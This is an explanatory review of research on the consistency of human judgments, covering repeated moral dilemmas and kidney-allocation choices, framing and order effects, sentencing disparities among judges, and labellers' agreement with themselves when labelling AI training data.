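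The transplant dilemma shows why the correlation can mislead. People changed their answers to it least, yet it has the second-lowest correlation, probably because most people firmly reject killing the patient, which leaves few differences between people for a correlation to measure.

The reversals were spread across many people rather than concentrated in a small, erratic group. If everyone had been equally likely to cross the midpoint on a given dilemma, the rates in the table imply that 41% of people would have crossed on none of the six. The actual figure was 46%.

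An earlier study by Helzer and colleagues (2017) also found a correlation of 0.66, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe their own result as a replication. But Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average yes/no answer across five dilemmas, while the later figure is for single dilemmas. If all the dilemmas measured the same attitude, a correlation of 0.66 for one rating would imply 0.91 for the average of five, by the formula for combined survey questions. The newer data therefore suggest more stability than the older data do, perhaps because a seven-point scale records more detail than a yes or no.

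Sacrificial dilemmas are designed to set moral concerns against each other, so judgments about them might be unusually unstable. To check this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked at questionnaires about general moral principles. For the five scales of one widely used questionnaire, the test-retest correlations were 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and 0.46 to 0.75 in another. Judgments about the dilemmas don't look unusually unstable by comparison, although the studies used different scales and intervals between tests.

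### Did people have reasons for changing?

It is reasonable for people to change their answer if they have thought about the case and found a better one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round to find out whether this had happened.

They reasoned that a change made for a reason should last. But people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it later, compared with people who had kept theirs. For changes of verdict, the odds were about five times as high. This evidence is indirect, because someone who finds a dilemma close is likely to change their answer again whatever caused the first change. Counting how many people went back to their original answer would give stronger evidence.

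About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. They made about 17% of the rating changes between the first two rounds, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. This suggests either that reasons played little part in the changes or that people can't report their reasons accurately. Scores on three tests of reflective or open-minded thinking also did not predict who would change a rating, though one of the tests worked poorly in this sample.

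The results lean towards arbitrary change. Giving people arguments or time to reconsider between rounds would be a stronger test.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Two answers a week apart can't show whether a person usually gives the same answer. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) questioned the same people in as many as ten sessions over two weeks. Each question described two patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Most pairs were new, but six appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the list of features to make the repeats hard to recognise.

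In the larger of their two experiments, 52 people completed at least half the questions, and each repeated pair appeared twice per session. These are two of the six pairs:

| | Easy pair, patient A | Easy pair, patient B | Hard pair, patient A | Hard pair, patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
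| Weekly work hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Underweight | Obese |
| **Share of all choices** | 99.2% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of presentations of the same case in which a person made their more common choice. Someone who picks the same patient in 8 of 10 presentations is 80% stable. The minimum is 50%, because the more common choice must account for at least half of the total. Someone choosing by coin toss would average about 59% over 20 presentations, so a score of 60% is close to random.

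Average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the three uncontroversial pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the three controversial pairs, where individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

On the controversial pairs, people disagreed with each other much more often than with themselves. On the hard pair in the table, two randomly chosen people would disagree about half the time, as they would if everyone answered by coin toss. But average stability was 86.4%, and given that average and the spread around it, two answers from the same person would differ only about a fifth of the time. Most people had a usual answer to this pair, but they were split almost evenly over which answer it was.

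Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the remaining variation. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they went against their usual choice than when they stuck to it (12.4 seconds compared with 9.1 on one pair). When prompted to confirm each choice, they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since both pairs in the table differ in all five features.

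The best predictor was how close the two patients were in the person's own estimation. To measure this, Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature a weight and predicts choices from the weighted differences:

log(probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B) = Σ weight × (A's value − B's value)

Suppose someone's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.2 for each year of waiting. Patient A would gain 10 more years than B, but B has waited 4 years longer. The weighted difference is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the model predicts that this person will choose A 55% of the time. If A would instead gain 20 more years than B, the difference is 1.2 and the prediction rises to 77%.

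Across the controversial pairs, stability rose with this difference (correlation of 0.43). The test is slightly circular, because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones. The follow-up study described below left the repeated pairs out of the estimates and found the same link.

Someone who considers two patients about equal candidates for a kidney may pick either one without being confused about their own values. Boerstler and colleagues accept this, but note that the patients will care who gets the kidney.

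### Unstable answers or a changed rule

In a follow-up study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) set out to separate two kinds of instability: a person may apply the same priorities erratically, or the priorities themselves may change. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because a system meant to follow someone's values should take account of a real change in those values but ignore erratic judgments caused by, for example, tiredness.

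The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks in at least three of five sessions. Leaving out those who dropped out or failed the checks probably makes people look more consistent than they are. Participants saw 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, now described by eight features, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often on pairs that required more tradeoffs.

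Keswani and colleagues used the repeated pairs to measure what they call response stability. To check whether a person's underlying rule had changed, they fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then compared the choices that two sessions' models predicted for 10,000 random pairs, using a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa that they call model stability. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

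Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on each measure.

| Repeated answers | Inferred rule | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with a simple rule and relied increasingly on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began with a more complex rule |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Went on using many features, with little change in the rule |
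| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Went on using many features, but changed how much each one counted |

The size of the last group doesn't show that 153 people changed their values, because a median split puts about half the people on each side whatever the data look like. The upward trend in how much their rules had shifted doesn't show it either, because Keswani and colleagues measured the shift as a running total, which can only grow. Comparing the groups is more informative, and this group's total grew fastest.

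The two measures are also hard to separate. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so if some are erratic, the estimated weights will differ between sessions even when the person's priorities have not changed. Erratic answers affecting both measures would be expected to produce a strong correlation like the one observed (0.65).

The earlier experiment shows how large this problem can be. Boerstler and colleagues fitted the same kind of models to simulated answers from someone who followed a fixed rule without error, and the models for different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. For real people, models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The researchers took the nine-point gap between real and simulated people as evidence that people change their rule. But a fixed rule with occasional errors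 would also produce a gap. A fairer comparison would simulate someone who makes errors as often as real people do.

The instability rises with the difficulty of the pair, which Keswani and colleagues take as evidence that it is not merely random, but random error would have the same effect. In the example with the two weights, the person's priorities never change, but their answers are much less consistent on the close pair than on the clear one.

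### How well a model predicts an unstable person

Keswani and colleagues also tested how instability affects predictions of people's choices. They trained two kinds of neural network separately for each person, using 80% of the person's answers to predict the rest. With one kind, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both, and the other kind gave similar results. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. It made more errors than the individual models in every group, but the gap between the most and least stable people was only 5 points.

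A model will predict erratic people's judgments badly even if the rule they follow stays the same. A better test of whether the rule is changing is whether the model's errors grow over time. If random error stays at the same level, predictions for next week will be no worse than predictions for tomorrow.

To test whether people's priorities changed, the researchers trained a model on one session and used it to predict answers in later ones. In the group that was unstable on both measures, errors rose significantly with time when the training data came from session one, three or four, but not when they came from session two. The other groups showed smaller increases. This is the best evidence in the study that some people's priorities changed, although participants who became more careless in later sessions would produce the same pattern.

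Even a real change in the rule someone uses is hard to interpret. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, in which case their early answers represent them better, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers do. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

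People's reports of what influenced their judgments may not match their choices. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings matched their choices least well among the people with the most stable answers, who reported using more features than they seemed to use. The difference between the groups was small.

### Changing the words or the order

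Changing how a case is presented shifts judgments systematically, on top of this random variation. In the classic example, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Petrinovich and O'Neill reported in 1996 that people were more willing to divert it when the question was worded as saving the five than as killing the one.

*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of such experiments, gives the wording of a similar 1993 study by Petrinovich. In one version, throwing the switch results in one death and doing nothing results in five. In the other, throwing the switch saves five people and doing nothing saves one. The versions are logically equivalent, but the first mentions only the deaths and the second only the people saved, so they draw attention to different people.

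Moral judgments also depend on the order in which people consider cases. In a 2008 study by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of people found it acceptable to divert the trolley when that case came first, compared with 78% when they had just considered pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Order barely affected judgments of the footbridge case (46% and 48%). *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* describes this as a ratchet, in which an earlier case can make people stricter about a later one but not more lenient. The review finds signs that journals favoured positive results, but concludes that the order effect is real.

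Comparing two cases side by side can reverse a moral judgment. In the experiments in *Moral preference reversals*, people rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few when they judged the two acts separately. When they judged them together, the ranking reversed, plausibly because the number of lives saved is hard to evaluate without another number to compare it with.

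Researchers also use different moral words as if they were interchangeable, asking in one study whether an act is "right" and in another whether it is "permissible". According to *It's not right but it's permitted*, the evidence on whether people treat these words as equivalent is mixed. Some of the disagreement between experiments may come from these differences in wording.

### Professional philosophers

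Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) report that experts also show these effects, which suggests that unfamiliarity with moral dilemmas does not explain them. In a 2012 study, the same researchers gave pairs of dilemmas in different orders to philosophers, other academics and non-academics, and the philosophers' answers shifted as much as those of the other groups. The 2015 experiments extended the finding to changes in wording and to people with expertise on the specific issues in the dilemmas.

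*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014), a survey of the evidence, reports the 2012 figures. One pair of dilemmas compared actively causing a death with letting someone die. The share of non-academics who judged the two equally good or bad varied by 11 percentage points depending on the order of the dilemmas. Among philosophers with a doctorate in ethics, it varied by 21 points.

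The order of the dilemmas also affected whether philosophers accepted the general principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. After reading the dilemmas, 62% of philosophers accepted it if the side-effect cases had come first, but only 46% did if those cases had come last. Among non-academics, acceptance shifted by 7 points in the opposite direction. Philosophers may have judged the principle by whether it fit the verdicts they had just given. If so, their training helped them keep their answers consistent with each other but didn't stop the order from influencing them.

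Experts may still be more stable over time than other people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not sample philosophers and leave that question open.

### Do these effects make moral intuitions unreliable?

Philosophers often treat judgments about particular cases as evidence for or against moral theories. Some of them, known as intuitionists, hold that a person can be justified in such a judgment without inferring it from anything else. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued against this in 2008. In outline, his argument is:

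1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, they are not justified without support from other beliefs.
2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances, and we ought to know this.
4. So, in those circumstances, our moral intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.

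He counts order effects as a kind of framing effect. The reasoning behind the second step is that if the wording or order is morally irrelevant, someone who would judge the same act right in one version and wrong in the other must be mistaken in one of those judgments.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but objects that the second leaves out the size of the framing effect. On this view, an intuition is unreliable only if framing is likely enough to determine it, and Sinnott-Armstrong had not shown how likely that was. He had suggested that a belief with a 45% chance of being wrong is not justified.

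Demaree-Cotton worked out how many moral judgments change when a case is presented differently. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Of the people who first read that he lied to a stranger, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse. Of those who read about the friend first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers from this 22-point difference that 78% of people would have judged the same in either order. Across 30 statistically significant effects, the share judging the same averaged about 80%. She thinks this is probably good enough for an intuition to be justified unless there is a specific reason to doubt it.

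The 80% is an upper limit because a difference between two groups shows only the net change, as in the survey experiment on forbidding and allowing speeches. In the car experiment, at least 22% of people would have changed their judgment, but as many as 46% might have if some changed in each direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, similarly argue that comparisons between groups cannot accurately show the extent of framing effects. They tested four types of framing effect by showing both versions to the same people, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

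Other features of Demaree-Cotton's calculation make people look less consistent than they are. She left out experiments that found no significant effect. Some of the largest effects came from changing the person in the story from "John" or "Jim" to "you", which she thinks may be morally relevant. Three of the four results below 70% came from one study with only 25 people in each order. Most of the experiments also used difficult dilemmas, and people probably hold firmer views on ordinary moral questions. The 99% stability on easy kidney choices supports her last point, though it measures stability under repetition and reordering within a case, not under wording meant to sway people.

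Comparing changed judgments with the 45% threshold also requires converting them into error rates. If 20% of people would give opposite answers to two equivalent versions of a case, each of those people is wrong about one version. If both versions are equally common, the average error rate is therefore at least 10%. For changed answers alone to guarantee a 45% error rate, 90% of people would have to change their answer.

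That arithmetic favours Demaree-Cotton, but it gives only a minimum error rate. Andow (2016) notes in *Reliable but not home free?* that people can be consistently wrong, so 80% consistency does not mean 80% reliability. For the same reason, framing experiments alone can never show that yes/no intuitions are wrong more than half the time. Demaree-Cotton's figure also leaves out random variation, and 14% of the dilemma ratings crossed the midpoint after a week even though the wording was the same.

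Andow grants that people's verdicts may be stable enough, but argues that framing is a problem even when it doesn't change them, because it changes how strongly people hold them. In one of the studies he cites, people rated on a six-point scale whether someone should refrain from diverting the trolley. The average rating was 4.08 in one order of cases and 2.68 in the other. Moral philosophers constantly weigh intuitions against each other, so a change in strength can alter which theory someone accepts. For example, two people may both believe that the state should help disabled people and that nobody should claim benefits they are not entitled to. They will still design different benefit systems if they differ in which belief they hold more strongly.

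As a remedy, he suggests relying on an intuition's content and disregarding how strong it feels. He doubts that philosophers could fully manage this, since they may do much of the weighing without noticing. People also usually settle a dilemma by deciding which of the competing considerations is stronger, and his remedy would rule that out.

How reliable judgments need to be depends partly on the stakes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare this to wanting an airplane to be more reliable than a skateboard. Stability of 86% might be enough for a survey of opinion on kidney allocation, but at that level one person's answer on one day is a poor basis for deciding which of two patients gets a kidney.

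## How consistent are judges given the same case?

In criminal courts, one person's judgment on one day routinely decides the outcome. When researchers give many judges the same case, the sentences differ widely, even though judges have legal training and the law expects them to treat similar offenders alike. Few studies have tested whether a judge would give the same sentence twice for the same case.

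### Fifty judges and the same files

In 1974, all 43 active federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont and seven senior judges took part in a sentencing experiment. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent them presentence reports, the files that probation officers prepare on convicted offenders. Twenty of the reports came from real cases, with names and dates changed, and covered the kinds of crime these courts usually see. No judge received a case that he or she had already sentenced in court.

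These are the prison terms in four of the cases, leaving out fines and any probation added to them:

| Case | Most severe | Twelfth most severe | Middle | Twelfth most lenient | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Extortion | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 8 years | 3 years |
| 2: Bank robbery | 18 years | 15 years | 10 years | 7½ years | 5 years |
| 6: Income tax | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |
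| 13: Counterfeiting | 18 months | 6 months | Probation | Probation | Probation |

The disagreement extended well beyond a few outliers. In the extortion case, a quarter of the judges gave at least 15 years and another quarter gave 8 years or less.

The judges also disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison at all. They were unanimous in only four of the twenty cases, and in those they all chose prison. In twelve cases, they would still have been divided even after leaving out the five most severe and five most lenient sentences.

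Parole would have reduced some of these differences. In the extortion case, the offender could have applied for release after one year under the most lenient sentence and after six years and eight months under the most severe. But parole does not reduce the difference between prison and probation.

Partridge and Eldridge considered whether the experiment exaggerated the disagreement. The judges never met the offenders, and nobody's freedom depended on their answers. A few of the sentences were unlawful, which suggests the judges took less care than they would in court. To see how much this mattered, Partridge and Eldridge looked at eight familiar types of case and at the 32 judges appointed before 1969, who could draw on years of similar decisions. These judges disagreed about as much as the whole group. Inexperience is therefore an unlikely explanation, though experienced judges can also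 be careless when nothing is at stake.

The experiment probably also reduced disagreement by giving every judge the same report. In practice, two probation officers might describe the same offender differently. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the results were a reasonable approximation of what happened in court.

### Are some judges simply severe?

Differences between consistently tough and consistently lenient judges explain only part of the disagreement. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the 50 judges' sentences in thirteen of the cases from 1 (most severe) to 50 (most lenient). Two judges were severe throughout and one was lenient throughout, but most of the others moved up and down the list. Twenty-nine judges had an average rank within three places of the midpoint, yet 26 of them were among the ten most severe in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another.

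The published ranks allow a rough estimate of how much overall severity mattered. Ranks from 1 to 50 have a standard deviation of 14.4. If the judges had drawn their ranks by lot in each case, their averages over thirteen cases would have a standard deviation of 14.4 / √13 = 4.0. The actual averages have a standard deviation of about 6.0. The share of the variance in ranks that reflects overall severity is therefore about

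(6.0² − 4.0²) / 14.4² = 0.10

Some judges really were more severe than others, but differences in severity explain only about a tenth of the variation in rank. Ranks don't show how many years separate two sentences, so they may understate the effect of very severe judges.

Partridge and Eldridge point out that the other nine-tenths could arise even if each judge had a rational and consistent approach to sentencing, as long as the approaches differed. One judge might be hard on tax evaders and another on drug dealers. The study could not show whether each judge was consistent, because each judge saw each case only once. It also defined disparity as different judges treating similar offenders differently, which excludes changes in one judge's mood.

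Judges also mix severity and leniency in real cases. Henrik Sigstad studied more than 2,900 cases in which several judges voted on the same defendant, including cases from the US Supreme Court and appeal courts in Norway and São Paulo. In BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), he reports that in up to half of the cases where the judges disagreed, a generally more lenient judge took the tougher position.

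This matters to economists who measure the effects of imprisonment by comparing defendants who happened to get a strict judge with those who got a lenient one. Their method traditionally assumes that the stricter of two judges is stricter in every case. Sigstad found that the exceptions to this mostly cancel out, because the judges who vote for the tougher outcome are still stricter on average than those who don't. A judge's reputation therefore predicts outcomes better across many cases than in any particular one.

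His evidence avoids the problem of invented or inconsequential cases because the votes decided what happened to real people. But judges on a panel can influence each other before they vote, so the votes may not show how each would have decided alone.

### How judges weigh the facts of a case

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports the first national survey of sentencing disagreement among US federal judges. Interviewers visited 264 judges in 1979, and the main analysis covers 208 of them. Each judge sentenced sixteen invented offenders, each described by seven facts such as the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's criminal record and the amount of money involved.

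Clancy and colleagues divided the variation in sentences into three parts: differences between the cases, differences in judges' overall severity, and interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, one judge may be especially hard on robbers and another on fraudsters.

| Decision | Cases | Judges' overall severity | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
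| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

Supervision and fines depended far more on who the judge was than on what the offender had done. Prison terms depended most on the facts of the case, but the experiment's design made that result more likely because it used extreme values for each fact, such as no arrests or twelve, and amounts under $1,000 or over $100,000. If the cases had been more similar, differences between judges would have accounted for a larger share of the variation.

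Converting the percentages into years avoids this problem. Clancy and colleagues give the sums of squared differences in prison terms, which can be divided by the number of sentences (208 × 16 = 3,328):

| Source of disagreement | Sum of squares | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' overall severity | 23,916 | 7.2 | 2.7 years |
| Interactions | 37,985 | 11.4 | 3.4 years |
| Both together | 61,901 | 18.6 | 4.3 years |

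A typical departure of 4.3 years is very large, given that the average prison term was seven years. The first row estimates level noise (differences in overall severity). The second row gives an upper limit on pattern noise (differences in how judges react to particular cases), because Clancy and colleagues say that this figure also includes some interactions between facts of the case. For example, pleading guilty reduced the average sentence for accomplices but not for the main offenders.

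Much of the disagreement was about principles. Judges' different reactions to six of the facts accounted for 22.8 of the 34 percentage points for interactions in prison terms. The largest part, 11.7 points, came from disagreement about how robbery compares with fraud, and another 4.8 points came from disagreement about how much a criminal record should count.

The judges also had different aims. Interviewers asked each judge about the main aim of the sentence in four of the sixteen cases. Across all sixteen, a majority named the same aim in only four cases, which was to deter other people in three of them and to rehabilitate the offender in the fourth. In half of the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave longer prison terms, while those who wanted to rehabilitate the offender gave shorter ones. However, the judges named their aims after choosing the sentences,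 so some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons.

In a smaller group of 116 judges, attitudes to punishment, political outlook and region explained about 40% of the variance in the average prison terms they gave. Liberal judges gave shorter terms than conservative ones, and southern judges gave longer terms than judges elsewhere. Averaging the sentences of many judges would reduce the effect of any one judge's outlook, but it would not show which outlook is right.

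### Short descriptions and a full court file

The judges saw only seven facts on a card, much less than they would normally know about a case. Clancy and colleagues accepted that more information might have reduced the disagreement, though they cited research suggesting that people who make sentencing and parole decisions rely on about five factors anyway. Critics also object that busy judges have little reason to think hard about an invented offender, so the apparent inconsistency might only reflect inattention.

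A Polish early-career judicial exam provides a much better test. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, analysed the answers of 232 candidates who had each sentenced the same defendant. The candidates worked from a court file of more than 100 pages, had six and a half hours, and had to justify their sentence at length, and their careers depended partly on the result.

They still disagreed about what kind of punishment to impose. According to a summary from Cambridge's Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, the sentences were divided as follows:

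| Punishment | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| Suspended prison sentence | 54% |
| Community service | 30% |
| Prison | 9% |
| Fine | 5% |

At these rates, two randomly chosen candidates would choose different kinds of punishment about 60% of the time. Candidates who agreed on the kind often disagreed on the amount. Prison terms ranged from a few months to several years, and the largest fines were many times the smallest.

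The candidates in the study had large disagreements despite having plenty of information, time and motivation, so short descriptions can't explain those disagreements. The candidates were also at a similar stage of their careers, which avoids the objection that earlier studies mixed new judges with experienced ones. Short descriptions may still exaggerate disagreement somewhat, but the study can't show by how much because nobody sentenced a shortened version of the same case.

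Experienced judges might agree more than exam candidates do, although the 1974 study found no sign that experience brought judges closer together. The exam could also have narrowed the spread of sentences if candidates tried to guess what the examiners wanted, or widened it if some misunderstood the law. Each candidate sentenced only one defendant, so a harsh sentence might reflect general severity, a strong reaction to that crime or a bad day.

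### The same judge on two occasions

In *Sentencing Disparity*, McFatter (1986) had nine state judges, six from Louisiana and three from Texas, sentence the same offenders for 13 crimes on two occasions. For most of the crimes, the disparity came mainly from individual judges changing their own sentences the second time, and less from lasting disagreements between judges.

If this is typical, much of the apparent disagreement between judges comes from inconsistency within each judge. But nine judges are too few for a precise estimate, and they came from only two states. The result also differs from the kidney experiment, where people disagreed with each other on a hard case much more often than they disagreed with themselves.

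Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, by contrast, consider pattern noise the largest component. Slides from the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, give the same ranking. The Next Big Idea Club's summary of *Noise* describes a smaller effect from a judge's mood or tiredness than McFatter's results suggest. According to the summary, a judge's decisions on different days "will, of course, not be completely different".

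Part of the conflict comes from how pattern noise is defined. *Noise* counts occasion noise (one judge's variation over time) as part of pattern noise, so a study could find that pattern noise is the largest component even if most of it came from passing moods. McFatter's finding conflicts with the book's view only if pattern noise means a judge's lasting reactions to particular kinds of case.

A study that shows each case once cannot tell the two apart. Suppose two judges sentence a robber and a fraudster, with these results in years:

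| Judge and offender | First sentence | Second sentence if reactions last | Second sentence if reactions pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, robber | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Judge A, fraudster | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Judge B, robber | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Judge B, fraudster | 6 | 6 | 2 |

After the first round, Judge A appears to be hard on robbers and Judge B on fraudsters. This is correct if their reactions last, but if the reactions pass, both judges average six years for the robber and four for the fraudster over the two rounds. The first column, the only one the 1974 and 1981 studies could measure, is the same in either case.

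Still, the 1981 survey allows a rough limit on random variation, because each fact appeared in several cases. A judge who is always hard on robbers will be hard on all eight of them, while passing reactions to individual cases will partly cancel out. The six facts left 11.2 of the 34 interaction points unexplained. Setting aside their average, a judge's sixteen sentences provide fifteen independent comparisons. Six measure reactions to these facts, and the other nine account for the unexplained 11.2 points. If those 11.2 points were all random, random variation would also have added about 11.2 × 6/9 = 7.5 points to the six. Random variation would then account for at most 19 points (11.2 + 7.5), leaving at least 15 for lasting differences in how judges weigh the facts.

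Overall severity added another 21 points, so by this estimate random variation caused no more than about a third of the disagreement, much less than McFatter's result suggests.

The two studies may differ because the federal judges sentenced all sixteen offenders in one interview. A judge in a bad mood that day would have been harsh on everyone and so appeared severe. This would have shown up in McFatter's design, since the mood would probably have changed by the second occasion. The evidence therefore doesn't establish which kind of noise is largest. Finding out would take a large study that repeated the cases on different days.

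Court records can't easily show how consistently judges decide the same case, because no two real cases are identical. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) discusses a study of an Israeli parole court that granted about 20% of applications just before lunch and about 60% just after. The original researchers suggested that the judges became tired or hungry and chose the easier decision, which was to refuse parole. Others have replied that the order of the cases wasn't random, so the applications heard after lunch may have been stronger.

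### Months and years

Judges can also give different sentences when the same question comes in a different format. Rachlinski and colleagues tested this at a conference of American judges in 2010. The judges read about a man who had stabbed another customer to death in a bar after learning that the victim had slept with his fiancée. A randomly chosen group wrote the prison sentence in years, and the rest wrote it in months. The researchers told the judges to ignore the maximum sentence in their own state.

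| Sentence written in | Judges | Average | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 71 | 9.7 years | 9 years | 6.8 years |
| Months | 60 | 5.5 years | 5 years | 3.5 years |

The average sentences in the two formats differ by 4.2 years, which is about as much as judges using the same format typically disagree. Averaging more sentences would not remove the difference between formats.

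Although any judge can convert nine years into 108 months, Rachlinski and colleagues think that the judges relied on a rough impression, and that 108 months seemed far too long to judges who would have found nine years about right.

Judges asked for a sentence in years may also have thought the offence was more serious, because some places use months for minor crimes and years for serious ones. Rachlinski and colleagues doubt this because the whole range of sentences shifted and experienced judges know that manslaughter is serious.

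Judges probably get used to their usual unit, so the result doesn't mean that courts which sentence in months are more lenient. In 1991, Finland encouraged its courts to set short sentences in days instead of months, and sentences then became shorter. But other reforms took effect at the same time, so the change of unit may not have been the cause.

The effect may also depend on the crime. Rachlinski and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that it could reverse for very short and very long sentences. With short ones, 24 months might sound longer than two years, and with long ones, judges might stop noticing the difference between 300 and 360 months.

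### The order of the cases

In another experiment, Rachlinski and colleagues asked judges to sentence two unrelated offenders and varied which came first. One offender had committed manslaughter and the other a lesser crime. For military judges, the lesser crime was threatening someone with an unloaded pistol. For judges in Arizona and the Netherlands, it was following a colleague home and assaulting him over a debt.

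The average sentences, in years, were:

| Judges | Lesser crime, sentenced first | Lesser crime, after manslaughter | Manslaughter, sentenced first | Manslaughter, after lesser crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 US military judges | 1.15 | 1.61 | 8.52 | 6.65 |
| 39 Arizona judges | 0.56 | 0.82 | 9.12 | 9.06 |
| 62 Dutch judges | 0.14 | 0.76 | 6.46 | 5.79 |

Four of the military judges sentenced only the manslaughter case, and the Dutch figures include suspended sentences.

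In all three groups, judges gave a longer sentence for the lesser crime when they had just sentenced the manslaughter case. The increase was about 40% among the military judges and 46% among the Arizona judges. The Dutch judges' average sentence increased more than fivefold, though from less than two months, and most of the increase was in suspended sentences.

The effect on the manslaughter sentence was less consistent. Military judges gave sentences almost two years shorter after sentencing the lesser crime, but the Arizona and Dutch judges showed no statistically reliable difference. These two groups resemble the people in the trolley experiments, who became stricter after considering another case but not more lenient. But with only 39 judges in Arizona and 62 in the Netherlands, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

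Where the sentences for the two crimes changed, they moved closer together. Rachlinski and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency for a number already in mind to pull later estimates towards it. A contrast effect would have moved the sentences further apart, because an assault would seem trivial after a killing and receive a shorter sentence.

They also tested anchoring by adding irrelevant numbers to damages claims, such as a legal limit far above what the injury was worth. In those experiments, some judges read a figure that others did not, so the results don't measure consistency between equivalent versions in the way the sentencing experiment does. In the sentencing experiment, all the judges in a group read the same two cases, and the number that influenced them was their own previous sentence.

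An experiment by Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggests one explanation of anchoring. People guessed a lower weight for a giraffe if they had just guessed the weight of a raccoon, but their estimates of the giraffe's height didn't change. They apparently had the same idea of how big a giraffe is but converted it into pounds differently. If sentencing works the same way, a judge can consider a crime equally serious each time and still choose a different prison term depending on the unit or the previous case.

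## How consistent are people who label text and images?

Developers train and test many AI systems on text and images that people have labelled, for example as "offensive" or "wedding". Researchers who collect such labels usually check whether different people agree, but seldom ask the same person to label the same item twice. In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of research on language software and found 56 that reported how far labellers agreed with themselves. Many of the other papers had no need to report this, but the number is still very low.

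More than half of the 56 papers were about machine translation. Fifteen didn't give enough detail to work out the time between the two rounds of labelling, and most of the others repeated items within a single session, when people may remember their first answer. The review lists the papers but not their agreement figures, so it gives no typical value. None of the papers discussed the possibility that a changed label might be valid or informative.

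### Contested items after two weeks

In Abercrombie and colleagues' own two-week experiment, the 16 labellers agreed with themselves more often than with each other on all four tasks.

| Task | Same person, both rounds | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
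| Does the expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| **Overall** | **74.2%** | **66.7%** |

People changed about a quarter of their labels. Every labeller's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so the inconsistency didn't come from just a few careless workers. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) describes an earlier experiment on hate speech that found almost the same self-agreement (74.5%) over a similar period.

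A quarter is probably too high an estimate for ordinary labelling, because the four-task experiment used only items on which previous labellers had disagreed. That choice may also explain why the two language tasks, which researchers tend to consider objective, were not clearly more consistent than the two social ones. Using only contested items from every task removes much of the difference in difficulty between tasks.

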